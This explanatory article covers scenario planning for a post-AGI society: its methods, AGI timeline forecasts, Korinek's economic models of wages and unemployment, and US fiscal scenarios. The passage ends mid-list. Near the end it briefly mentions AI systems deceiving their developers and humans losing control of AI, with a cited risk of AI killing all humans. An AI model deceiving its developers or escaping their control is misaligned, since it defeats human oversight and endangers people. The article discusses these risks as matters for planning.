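# Scenario planning for a post-AGI society

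## What a transition plan is and the methods it borrows

Scenario planning for a post-AGI society means deciding in advance what governments, companies and citizens should do once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though the exact threshold is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. It adopts one of the more modest, AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The most demanding definition on the list requires AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

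A transition plan is a written account of who should do what before, during and after the arrival of AGI, and under which conditions. Economists, think tanks, AI companies and philosophers have all produced such plans, in very different forms. One consists of growth rates and wage paths, another is a month-by-month story, and another ties tax measures to the unemployment rate. Some set only minimum demands, which are conditions that every acceptable outcome must meet, and leave the rest open. Most of the plans draw on methods that military and corporate planners developed between the 1950s and the 1980s, and on terms that are easy to confuse.

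### Forecasts, scenarios and contingency plans

Take the loss of office jobs. An economist who sees a 30 per cent chance that clerical employment in her country will halve by 2035 has made a forecast: a claim about what will happen, with a date and a probability, which anyone can check in 2035. (The figure is invented, like the others in this example.)

An exploratory scenario starts from the present and follows one chain of events that could happen. For example, insurers might stop replacing claims handlers who retire, and banks might merge their back offices. Graduates who would have started there take jobs that don't require a degree, and wage tax revenue falls just as more people claim benefits. The scenario doesn't have to be the most likely one. In a good exploratory scenario, each step follows from the one before, and the reader finds a problem she had overlooked, such as the fall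 in tax revenue.

A normative scenario describes a future its author wants and a way to reach it. For example, a scenario might have former office staff in 2040 working two days a week and living partly on dividends from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. The usual way to build one is backcasting, which means reasoning from the desired future back to the steps that would lead there. To pay a decent dividend in 2040, the fund would probably have to buy its shares by the early 2030s, before they become too expensive, so parliament would have to set it up soon.

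A contingency plan is a set of measures that an authority prepares in advance and uses only if a stated condition, called the trigger, occurs. For example, a state might plan to extend unemployment insurance from six months to eighteen and pay for retraining if clerical employment falls by 5 per cent within a year.

Confusing these causes harm. Readers often take a vivid exploratory scenario for its author's forecast. AI 2027, a 2025 story about a race to build AI far more capable than any human, ran this risk from the start. Mistaking a normative scenario for an exploratory one is arguably worse, because people then expect what the author only hoped for, and nobody asks who will pay for the fund. A government can also have many contingency plans for job losses without having decided what sort of working life it wants afterwards.

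### Where the methods came from

Most histories of scenario planning start with Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked for the US military at RAND in the 1950s. There had never been a war between nuclear powers, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote accounts of possible futures as if by people living in them, and called them scenarios. Critics attacked the technique fiercely when he used it to suggest that one side could win a nuclear war. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, where he extended the technique to social forecasting and public policy. In France, over roughly the same years, Gaston Berger was developing what he called *la prospective*, which used descriptions of a desirable future to guide public policy. The field has therefore included both exploratory scenarios, like Kahn's, and normative ones, like Berger's, almost from the start.

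Pierre Wack brought the method into business. He began work on scenarios at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, when large firms still planned for an "official future", usually by extending current trends in a straight line. Wack separated what was bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and his group described futures in which the oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Arab producers cut supply in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had at least considered such a future beforehand. Wack cared more about changing what managers took for granted before they chose a strategy than about having predicted the event. Other organisations soon copied the method. In a survey that Diffenbach published in 1983, 68 per cent of the large organisations that replied used alternative scenarios.

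Backcasting came out of the energy debates of the 1970s, when Amory Lovins, an American physicist, argued for choosing the energy system one wanted and working back to the decisions it required. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the procedure in 1982. He objected that ordinary demand forecasts assumed present policy would continue, so a study meant to inform a choice had already assumed the answer. The same objection applies to a good deal of writing about AGI that treats the speed of development as beyond anyone's control.

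### The steps of a scenario exercise

Suppose a labour ministry wants to run an exercise on office jobs. It has to start with a question about a decision a minister can make, such as "Which support for office workers should we have in place by 2032?" A question like "What will AI do to work?" is too broad.

The team then lists the driving forces that will shape the answer: the cost of running AI systems, the length of task they can finish without help, liability law, collective agreements, and the age of the workforce. Some of these, such as ageing, are important and fairly predictable, so they take the same form in every scenario. Forces that are very important but hard to predict are called critical uncertainties. The ministry might choose two: whether AI takes over whole jobs or only parts of them, and whether the profits are spread through taxes or stay with a few owners. Combining the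 two possible outcomes of each gives four scenarios.

Shell's planners preferred to write seven to nine short sketches and cut them to two or three before drafting anything at length. Practitioners still tend to advise about three, since a larger set is hard to keep in mind. Each remaining sketch becomes a history with dates, actors and causes. Writing these histories is slow but probably provides much of the benefit, because causal gaps are much easier to notice in a narrative than in a table.

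The team then tests every candidate policy against every scenario. A two-year course that retrains bookkeepers as auditors works well if AI takes over only parts of jobs, but wastes the participants' time if auditing jobs disappear too. Longer unemployment insurance isn't the best choice in either scenario but is tolerable in both, which makes it a robust policy. Some planners also calculate each policy's regret, which is the gap between what it achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there.

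The last step is to choose signposts, observable facts that indicate which scenario is coming about. These could include the number of advertisements for graduate office jobs and the share of insurance claims that no human reads. A signpost becomes a trigger once somebody decides in advance how to respond to it, and those decisions are the beginnings of a contingency plan.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

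There is little evidence that scenario planning works, and most of it is anecdotal. Most of the anecdotes come from Shell, whose analysts publicly credited the method with making the company the largest in the world, a claim that has no comparison group. Few organisations have used scenario planning consistently, and a proper trial is unlikely ever to take place because the plans cover decades. In the early 1980s, an internal audit by a team under Arie de Geus found that Shell's scenarios had often failed to change strategy. The team traced the failure to how managers made decisions afterwards, not to the scenarios, which were sound enough.

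Psychologists have tested parts of the method, with mixed results. In experiments by Paul Schoemaker, business students who had worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges when they estimated uncertain quantities, which is an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. The findings on probabilities are discouraging. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability because detail makes a story seem more likely, but a break that includes an invasion cannot be likelier than a break of any kind. Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' predictions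 over two decades, also ran scenario exercises with some of them, and found that the total probability they gave to all the possible outcomes rose to well over 100 per cent.

So a scenario is a reasonable tool for finding out where a policy fails, but a bad one for judging how likely that failure is. Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario can also change the outcome it describes, because people read it and react. If a ministry publishes a convincing account of mass office unemployment, students may avoid accountancy and the account may never come true. That is a nuisance for a forecaster, but a planner may have written the scenario to prompt that reaction.

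### Why the date of AGI cannot anchor a plan

Informed people's estimates of when AGI will arrive are more than twenty years apart, so a government needs to plan for several scenarios instead of writing one timetable.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts at the slow end, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters (people with strong records on forecasting questions). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100,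 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median of 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, someone who held the experts' median views would reach a 50% chance of AGI at some date between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is at the other end. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2028. The group defines AGI as "top-expert-dominating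 AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The definitions differ in ways that pull in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project requires more skill, since it compares AI with the best experts rather than the top tenth of a profession. The panel's question doesn't assume that development goes ahead unhindered, and its conditions on price, commercial availability and agreement among the panellists push the date back. But these conditions probably don't explain a gap of two decades, so the two groups must also expect different things. If AI that beats every expert at nearly everything existed in 2028, somebody would surely be selling it at five times a human salary long before 2050.

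Neither position is very secure. The AI Futures Project has moved a long way in a short time. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. They moved in November, chiefly because of one report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

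Outsiders cannot tell how good METR's evidence was. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of task AI can manage in real work is growing much more slowly than these forecasts imply. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the equivalent, so his figures and METR's describe different companies.

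Forecasters who expect slower progress also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The panel's median expert, for example, expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would, with 80 per cent reliability, complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

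TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* draws a useful lesson for planning from the same dispute. He puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under even. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the decisive events come later. He is in effect asking for robust policy, and the need for it is the main reason people who plan for AGI write several scenarios.

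### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; businesses and public bodies routinely use such systems; and the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its effects. One person can therefore predict AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on labour until 2045, and both can be right.

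Adoption can lag capability by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND team cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The RAND team attributes some of that gap to the wording of the questions, but the later date also depends on employers handing the work over. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own adoption.

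Safety and security measures therefore have to respond to AI capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it. Labour and education policy can wait for observed changes in the economy, which in the RAND team's view leaves more time to watch and adjust. This is sensible as long as deployment stays slow. If firms switched to AI within a year or two, a trigger based on unemployment figures would fire after most office jobs had gone, so a ministry that takes that scenario seriously needs an earlier signpost.

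Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts of AGI as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, as something plausible and serious enough to prepare for whatever its exact probability. They also want explicit triggers for revising assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research. The paper synthesises existing work and contains no new data. Language models drafted most of it under the direction of Sarma and colleagues, who then checked it. Its distinctions are more useful to a planner than the dates it collects, several of which became outdated within the year.

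### The 2025 workshop on post-AGI civilisation

On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, with researchers from universities, AI companies, government and philanthropy. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust spoke on scenario planning for the economic effects of AI. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope presented two scenarios, one where countries coordinate to hold back autonomous AGI and keep AI as a tool, and one where development is decentralised. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative societies can survive against rivals that care only about growth and resources.

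In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said he had hoped the day would make more people realise that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that it might instead leave the impression of experts calmly handling the situation. In his view, nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. Planners would call this the lack of a credible normative scenario. He also regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, including implausible ones. He thought experts speculate too little, perhaps because it looks amateurish.

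## Korinek's economic scenarios for the transition

Duvenaud wanted more precise hypotheses about life after AGI, and economists have supplied some quantitative ones. Anton Korinek presented his in a 2023 essay, a formal model in 2024, and a much more detailed model published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI systems. Wages collapse as AGI approaches in the 2024 model, but average wages rise even in the extreme scenario of the 2026 model. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, so a planner needs to know how the models work before using either result.

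### The case for a portfolio of plans

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an essay in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, starts from a disagreement about the human brain. On one view, there is no limit to how complex a task people can do, so whenever machines take over simple work, people move on to harder work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. On the other view, the brain is a computer of finite capacity, which limits how complex a task people can do. Once machines can do the hardest of those tasks, people have no harder work to move on to.

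Korinek wrote scenarios for both views because he didn't know which was right. In "business as usual", AI automates some cognitive work, and displaced workers find jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones. In the "baseline" scenario, AI can do all human work within 20 years, and in the "aggressive" scenario within five. He gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent.

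Korinek advised governments to plan for more than one economic future, just as investors buy several shares when they can't tell which will rise. He wanted governments to stress-test their taxes, benefits and financial rules against every scenario, repair whatever failed, and have experts regularly revise the scenarios' probabilities. One of his examples is a small basic income that the state can increase when necessary. It costs little under business as usual, and if wages collapse, the register of recipients and the payment system already exist.

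The comparison with investing is limited because a state can't split a pension system between two possible futures the way an investor can split her money between two companies. A probability above 10 per cent is a good reason for cheap preparations, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on expensive ones, or what to do about a policy that helps in one scenario and does damage in another. The argument works best for measures like the small basic income, which cost little until somebody needs them.

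### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The wage paths in the essay came from a model that Korinek was building with Donghyun Suh. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break all work down into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank the tasks by complexity, *i*, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs. A distribution function, Φ(*i*), gives the share of tasks with complexity *i* or less. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below an automation index, *I*, which grows exponentially, as computing power has.

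The tasks are complements, meaning a lot of one can't make up for a lack of another. A hospital with unlimited laboratory capacity still needs somebody to draw blood. As long as only people can do many of the tasks, their work is the bottleneck and employers pay well for it.

Automation can raise wages at first and later make them collapse, even while people still do some work that machines can't. In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers, and machines can do its accounts but not its home visits. If the visits take 90 workers, labour is scarce, and cheaper accounts raise wages because the economy becomes richer and demand for visits rises. Then machines learn to handle most visits too, and the rest need only 20 workers. The other 80 have to do work that a machine could do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. Since they can also apply for the 20 remaining jobs,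 pay there falls to the same level.

Investment pushes wages up, because an economy with more machines produces more and has a greater need for the tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If there is a hardest task, automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no hardest task, wages can rise forever as long as enough very complex tasks remain. Otherwise, they eventually collapse.

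Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. Under business as usual, output and wages grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century. In the two AGI scenarios, which reach full automation in 20 years and in five, growth is up to ten times faster and wages collapse before automation is complete. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek puts the start of the collapse in year 3 of the five-year scenario. The fourth scenario has a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, followed by a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse at first, then recover once investment has caught up.

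The fourth scenario is hard to plan for because its early wage figures look much like those of the aggressive scenario. It calls for a few years of support, whereas the aggressive scenario calls for a permanent source of income other than work. Planners therefore can't rely on wages alone to decide which response to trigger.

If the aggressive scenario is dated from the essay's publication, wages should have begun to fall by about 2026. Korinek's 2026 paper describes AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. This is evidence against the aggressive scenario on its original dates, but it isn't decisive, because the model leaves out the lag between capability and adoption.

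Korinek and Suh also looked at ways to keep wages up. Society could reserve certain jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, and enough of these would keep labour scarce even when machines could do everything. It could also slow automation, which benefits workers but gives up a growing fraction of output. In its tiered plan for job losses, Anthropic cites the paper for the possibility that output doubles while wages collapse.

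### The Anthropic Institute model

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, signed an open letter asking policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Two months later Korinek, by then at Anthropic, published his third set of scenarios through the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ask what the US economy would look like in January 2030 if AI did a given share of its cognitive work, rather than what happens once machines can do everything.

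Their basic unit is the single performance of a task, such as the review of one contract. Total output, *Y*, combines all of these:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Σ means the sum over every performance *i*, *yᵢ* is the output of that performance, and *ωᵢ* is its share of total spending in 2024, before AI had spread. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when prices change. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so tasks are complements, as in the 2024 model. Labour or capital can produce each performance:

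yᵢ = A·α_L·ℓᵢ + α_K·kᵢ

Here *ℓᵢ* and *kᵢ* are the labour and capital used in task *i*, *α_L* and *α_K* are their productivity at that task, and *A* is the stock of ideas, which makes workers better at every task. Firms pay a wage, *w*, for labour and a rental price, *r*, for capital, and use whichever does the task more cheaply. Capital includes the computers that run AI.

AI enters the model through five numbers:

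- *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by what workers earned from them before AI.
- *d* is the share of performances of those tasks in which people actually use AI, so *m* × *d* is the share of all such work done with AI.
- *a* is the productivity gain each time, in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means 57 per cent more productive.
- *ψ* is the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one.
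- *ρ* is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated.

The model multiplies capability (*m*) by adoption (*d*), so the two count equally. Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI capable of amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

The capital stock, *K*, grows by *ε* per cent for every 1 per cent that *r* rises above its path without AI, and Korinek and colleagues set *ε* at 3. The stock of ideas, *A*, grows at the rate ν·R^λ·A^(φ−1), where *R* is research spending, *ν* is a scaling constant and *λ* is the return to research, set at 1. The exponent *φ* − 1 is −2.86, so new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate.

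### How displaced workers look for jobs

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (*C*), meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 per cent of them. All other occupations (*N*), from electricians to care assistants, employ the rest. In the model, AI can take over tasks only in the cognitive group.

As AI spreads, firms need fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. A large enough pay cut would keep everyone employed, but pay adjusts slowly. The parameter *ξ*, set at 0.5, is the share of the gap between the actual wage and this lower wage that remains after a year. While pay adjusts, firms stop replacing workers who quit, then lay off any remaining surplus workers.

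Those who lose their jobs look for work in both groups, but a software engineer doesn't become an electrician overnight. The model therefore counts each person's search outside their own group at only a fraction, *μ*, of its normal value. If *U_C* and *U_N* are the unemployed from each group, the effective search for jobs in the other occupations is S = U_N + μ·U_C. Employers there advertise enough jobs, *v*, to replace people who quit and to fill a fraction, *θ*, of their remaining shortfall each month. The number of people hired, *H*, is then

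H = χ·S·v / (S^ι + v^ι)^(1/ι)

where *χ* (0.76) is the efficiency of matching and *ι* (1.27) controls how quickly extra applicants stop producing extra hires. This form ensures that hires never exceed the number of openings or effective searchers. The same equation governs hiring in the cognitive group, with the groups reversed.

Korinek and colleagues used official surveys to estimate how the labour market normally works. For instance, one in seven people who find a job changes group, which implies a *μ* of 0.17. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, with *m* at 0.14, based on the tasks for which people use Claude at work, and *d* at 0.10, based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions. The last column of the table gives median answers from a survey of US adults.

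| Assumption for 2030 | Symbol | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | m | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Share of those performances using AI | d | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Productivity gain (logarithm) | a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fraction of AI use that replaces workers | ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| New human tasks per automated task | ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | not asked |
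| Value of searching outside one's group | μ | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| Share of shortfall advertised per month | θ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | not asked |

### Three economies in 2030

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effects, the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023, and the extreme one is similar to accounts such as AI 2027. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios.

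| Result in January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
| GDP, % above no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 8.6 |
| Labour share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 57.2 |
| Average wage, % above no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| Cognitive wage, same measure | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 | 0.6 |
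| Wage in other occupations, same measure | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 | 6.4 |
| Unemployment, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Cognitive unemployment, % | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 4.6 |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and practically all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers lose 31 per cent of their combined pay, and workers in other occupations gain nearly the same amount. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would fully compensate cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that no government has ever made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

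In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of tasks. Raising that share to 50 per cent, with everything else the same, increases GDP much more than wages. Solving the paper's equations for both cases, without the small contribution from faster research, shows AI performing 20 per cent of the work instead of 12. If firms could rent any amount of capital at the old price, wages would end up about 9 per cent above their no-AI path instead of 5. But three quarters of the work AI performs uses capital in place of workers, and the extra demand raises the rental price of capital by 7.7 per cent instead of 4.6. The owners of capital therefore collect much of the saving, and wages end up only 2.7 per cent higher instead of 1.7, while GDP is 15.5 per cent higher instead of 8.9.

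These figures are for an economy in which everyone has already found a new job. For the economy to reach that point, cognitive employment has to fall by 8.4 per cent instead of 4.8, so more people look for work outside their occupations and cognitive pay falls further behind the average.

### What Americans expect

The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults for the study in August 2026. It asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how widely people would use AI. It also asked how much time AI saves, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of the eight tasks by 2030, and expected a displaced worker's search to take about eight months. Opinions differed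 widely. About 30 per cent thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent thought it at least halves the time.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median results are close to the substantial scenario, though about 10 per cent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme one, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

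That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment. For everything the survey didn't cover, such as new human tasks or the supply of capital, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario. The capability figure also depends heavily on the wording of the question. Judging by the list of eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71 per cent of knowledge work by 2030. Asked about their own working hours, cognitive workers gave a median of only 27 per cent. Applied to the whole economy, the lower figure would put *m* at about 0.17, below the modest scenario.

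### How firm are the numbers?

Korinek and colleagues reran the two larger scenarios with different values for the two parameters they were least sure of. One was *ε*, which describes the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 30.1 per cent above the no-AI path if capital is available without limit at the old price, 9.7 per cent above it if *ε* is 3, and 9.2 per cent below it if *ε* is 1. So whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on how fast the economy can add data centres and other capital. This is the same race as in the 2024 model, except that *ε* now represents investment.

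The other was the speed at which cognitive pay adjusts. If it adjusts at once, extreme-scenario unemployment is only 3.1 per cent, but cognitive pay is 42 per cent below its no-AI path. If it adjusts very slowly (*ξ* = 0.9), pay holds up and unemployment reaches 15.2 per cent. The economics literature has no agreed value for *ξ*, so the headline figure of nearly 12 per cent is one point in a wide range. A contingency plan triggered only by unemployment could never take effect in the extreme scenario if the damage came through pay.

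A combination of assumptions that appears only in a footnote may be harder for a government to handle than the extreme scenario. In it, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks for them, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 per cent of that gain, so a plan that relies on growth to pay for compensation would have little to spare.

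### Four scenarios for the US budget

A model that ends in 2030 is of little use for questions about pensions or public debt. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks 30 years ahead. It starts from Congressional Budget Office projections, in which US federal debt grows from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent, and adds further effects of AI.

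In the first scenario, business productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster and all incomes rise in proportion. The second has the same growth, but the extra income goes entirely to the richest fifth. The third adds job losses equal to 2 per cent of the workforce, and the new jobs that emerge don't suit the people who lost the old ones. In the fourth, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster, 6 per cent of workers lose their jobs, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

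Faster growth reduces the debt by 39 per cent of GDP in the first scenario. The reduction is about 49 per cent in the second and third, because the rich pay higher tax rates. Most of the improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. Governments have usually kept revenue and much of their spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. Planners who count on it are assuming that pensioners will accept pensions that rise more slowly than wages.

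Dynan and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, and conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. Of the measures they discuss, unemployment insurance probably comes closest to meeting that standard. It already exists, it pays out regardless of what caused the job loss, and it costs little extra if few people lose their jobs. It usually replaces about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That may be too short for somebody who has to learn a new occupation, but longer payments also make people search less urgently. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to accept a worse job, would cover a loss that unemployment insurance does not.

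However, a policy can only be shown to be robust to the scenarios it has been tested on. In the harshest of these four, unemployment gradually rises by 2 percentage points, while in Anthropic's extreme scenario it rises by 8 points in under four years. Unemployment insurance that copes with the first could easily run out of money or staff in the second. In its search for least-regret policies, Google DeepMind also tries to rank measures by how badly they can fail.

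### Which results were assumed?

Some of the 2026 results restate the assumptions. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) lists AI doing nearly a third of the economy's work alongside 32 per cent more GDP, but the first figure comes directly from the inputs (0.50 × 0.60). Most of the shift from labour to capital also follows from four assumptions, ρ, ψ, m and d. Multiplying the original 60 per cent labour share by 1 − (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d gives 59.4, 56.0 and 43.8 per cent for the three scenarios, close to the full model's 59.4, 56.1 and 45.2.

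Faster research has little effect for a similar reason. Even in the extreme scenario, it makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. But new ideas in the model can't make AI more capable, because each scenario fixes AI's capabilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound, and at least two outside reviewers thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

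They also report that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. This follows from starting all three at the same point in 2026. Unemployment figures will therefore be little help in telling the scenarios apart before then, but AI use should diverge sooner. On the paper's assumed growth curves, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 1.9, 2.8 or 4.5 per cent a year later, depending on the scenario. If statisticians can measure that share accurately enough, they could use it to tell which scenario is unfolding much earlier than they could from unemployment.

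The model's more useful results are about how its parts interact. For example, wages can stagnate while GDP grows quickly, and a shortage of capital is enough to cause this.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. This also explains why average wages rise in the 2026 model but collapsed in the 2024 one. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work is a third higher because machines can't do that work, and displaced office staff can eventually move into it. If capable robots arrived in the 2030s, there would be less of this work for people, and wages could collapse as in the 2024 model. Retraining an accountant as an electrician looks sensible up to 2030, but the model can't show whether that job would last until she retires.

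Anthropic has an interest in how people see its technology, and its own data on Claude use shaped several of the assumptions. But it showed the draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu and David Autor, and published criticisms that it hasn't resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Others saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. The company didn't ask any of them to endorse the conclusions.

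The model's most serious omissions concern what can go wrong. It leaves out the further job losses that occur when people who lose their jobs spend less, so it probably understates unemployment in the extreme scenario. It also leaves out financial crashes, government responses to events, political struggles over who gets the gains, and war. None of its scenarios has people losing control of AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mentioned this omission alongside a recent statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10 per cent. In 2023 Korinek urged policymakers to take seriously three scenarios to which he gave odds of more than 10 per cent each. By that standard, the set of scenarios should also include the catastrophe Hubinger described.

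## Scenarios told as stories, including AI 2027

Wars, thefts and AI systems that deceive their developers are hard to fit into an economic model, so people who want to plan for them usually write stories. Some, like the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, write several short stories that begin in the same present and end in different futures. Others, like the AI Futures Project, follow one path in great detail. Both groups finished their scenarios in April 2025.

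### How the Centre for Future Generations built its futures

The Centre (CFG) began with 25 developments that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then cut the list to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It left out job losses because they mostly follow from how capable AI is, and a Chinese move against Taiwan because it matters mainly through its effects on other things, such as the supply of chips.

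Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold? Has anybody released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system trained with more than 10²⁷ operations? Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits for the most powerful models? The other six concern:

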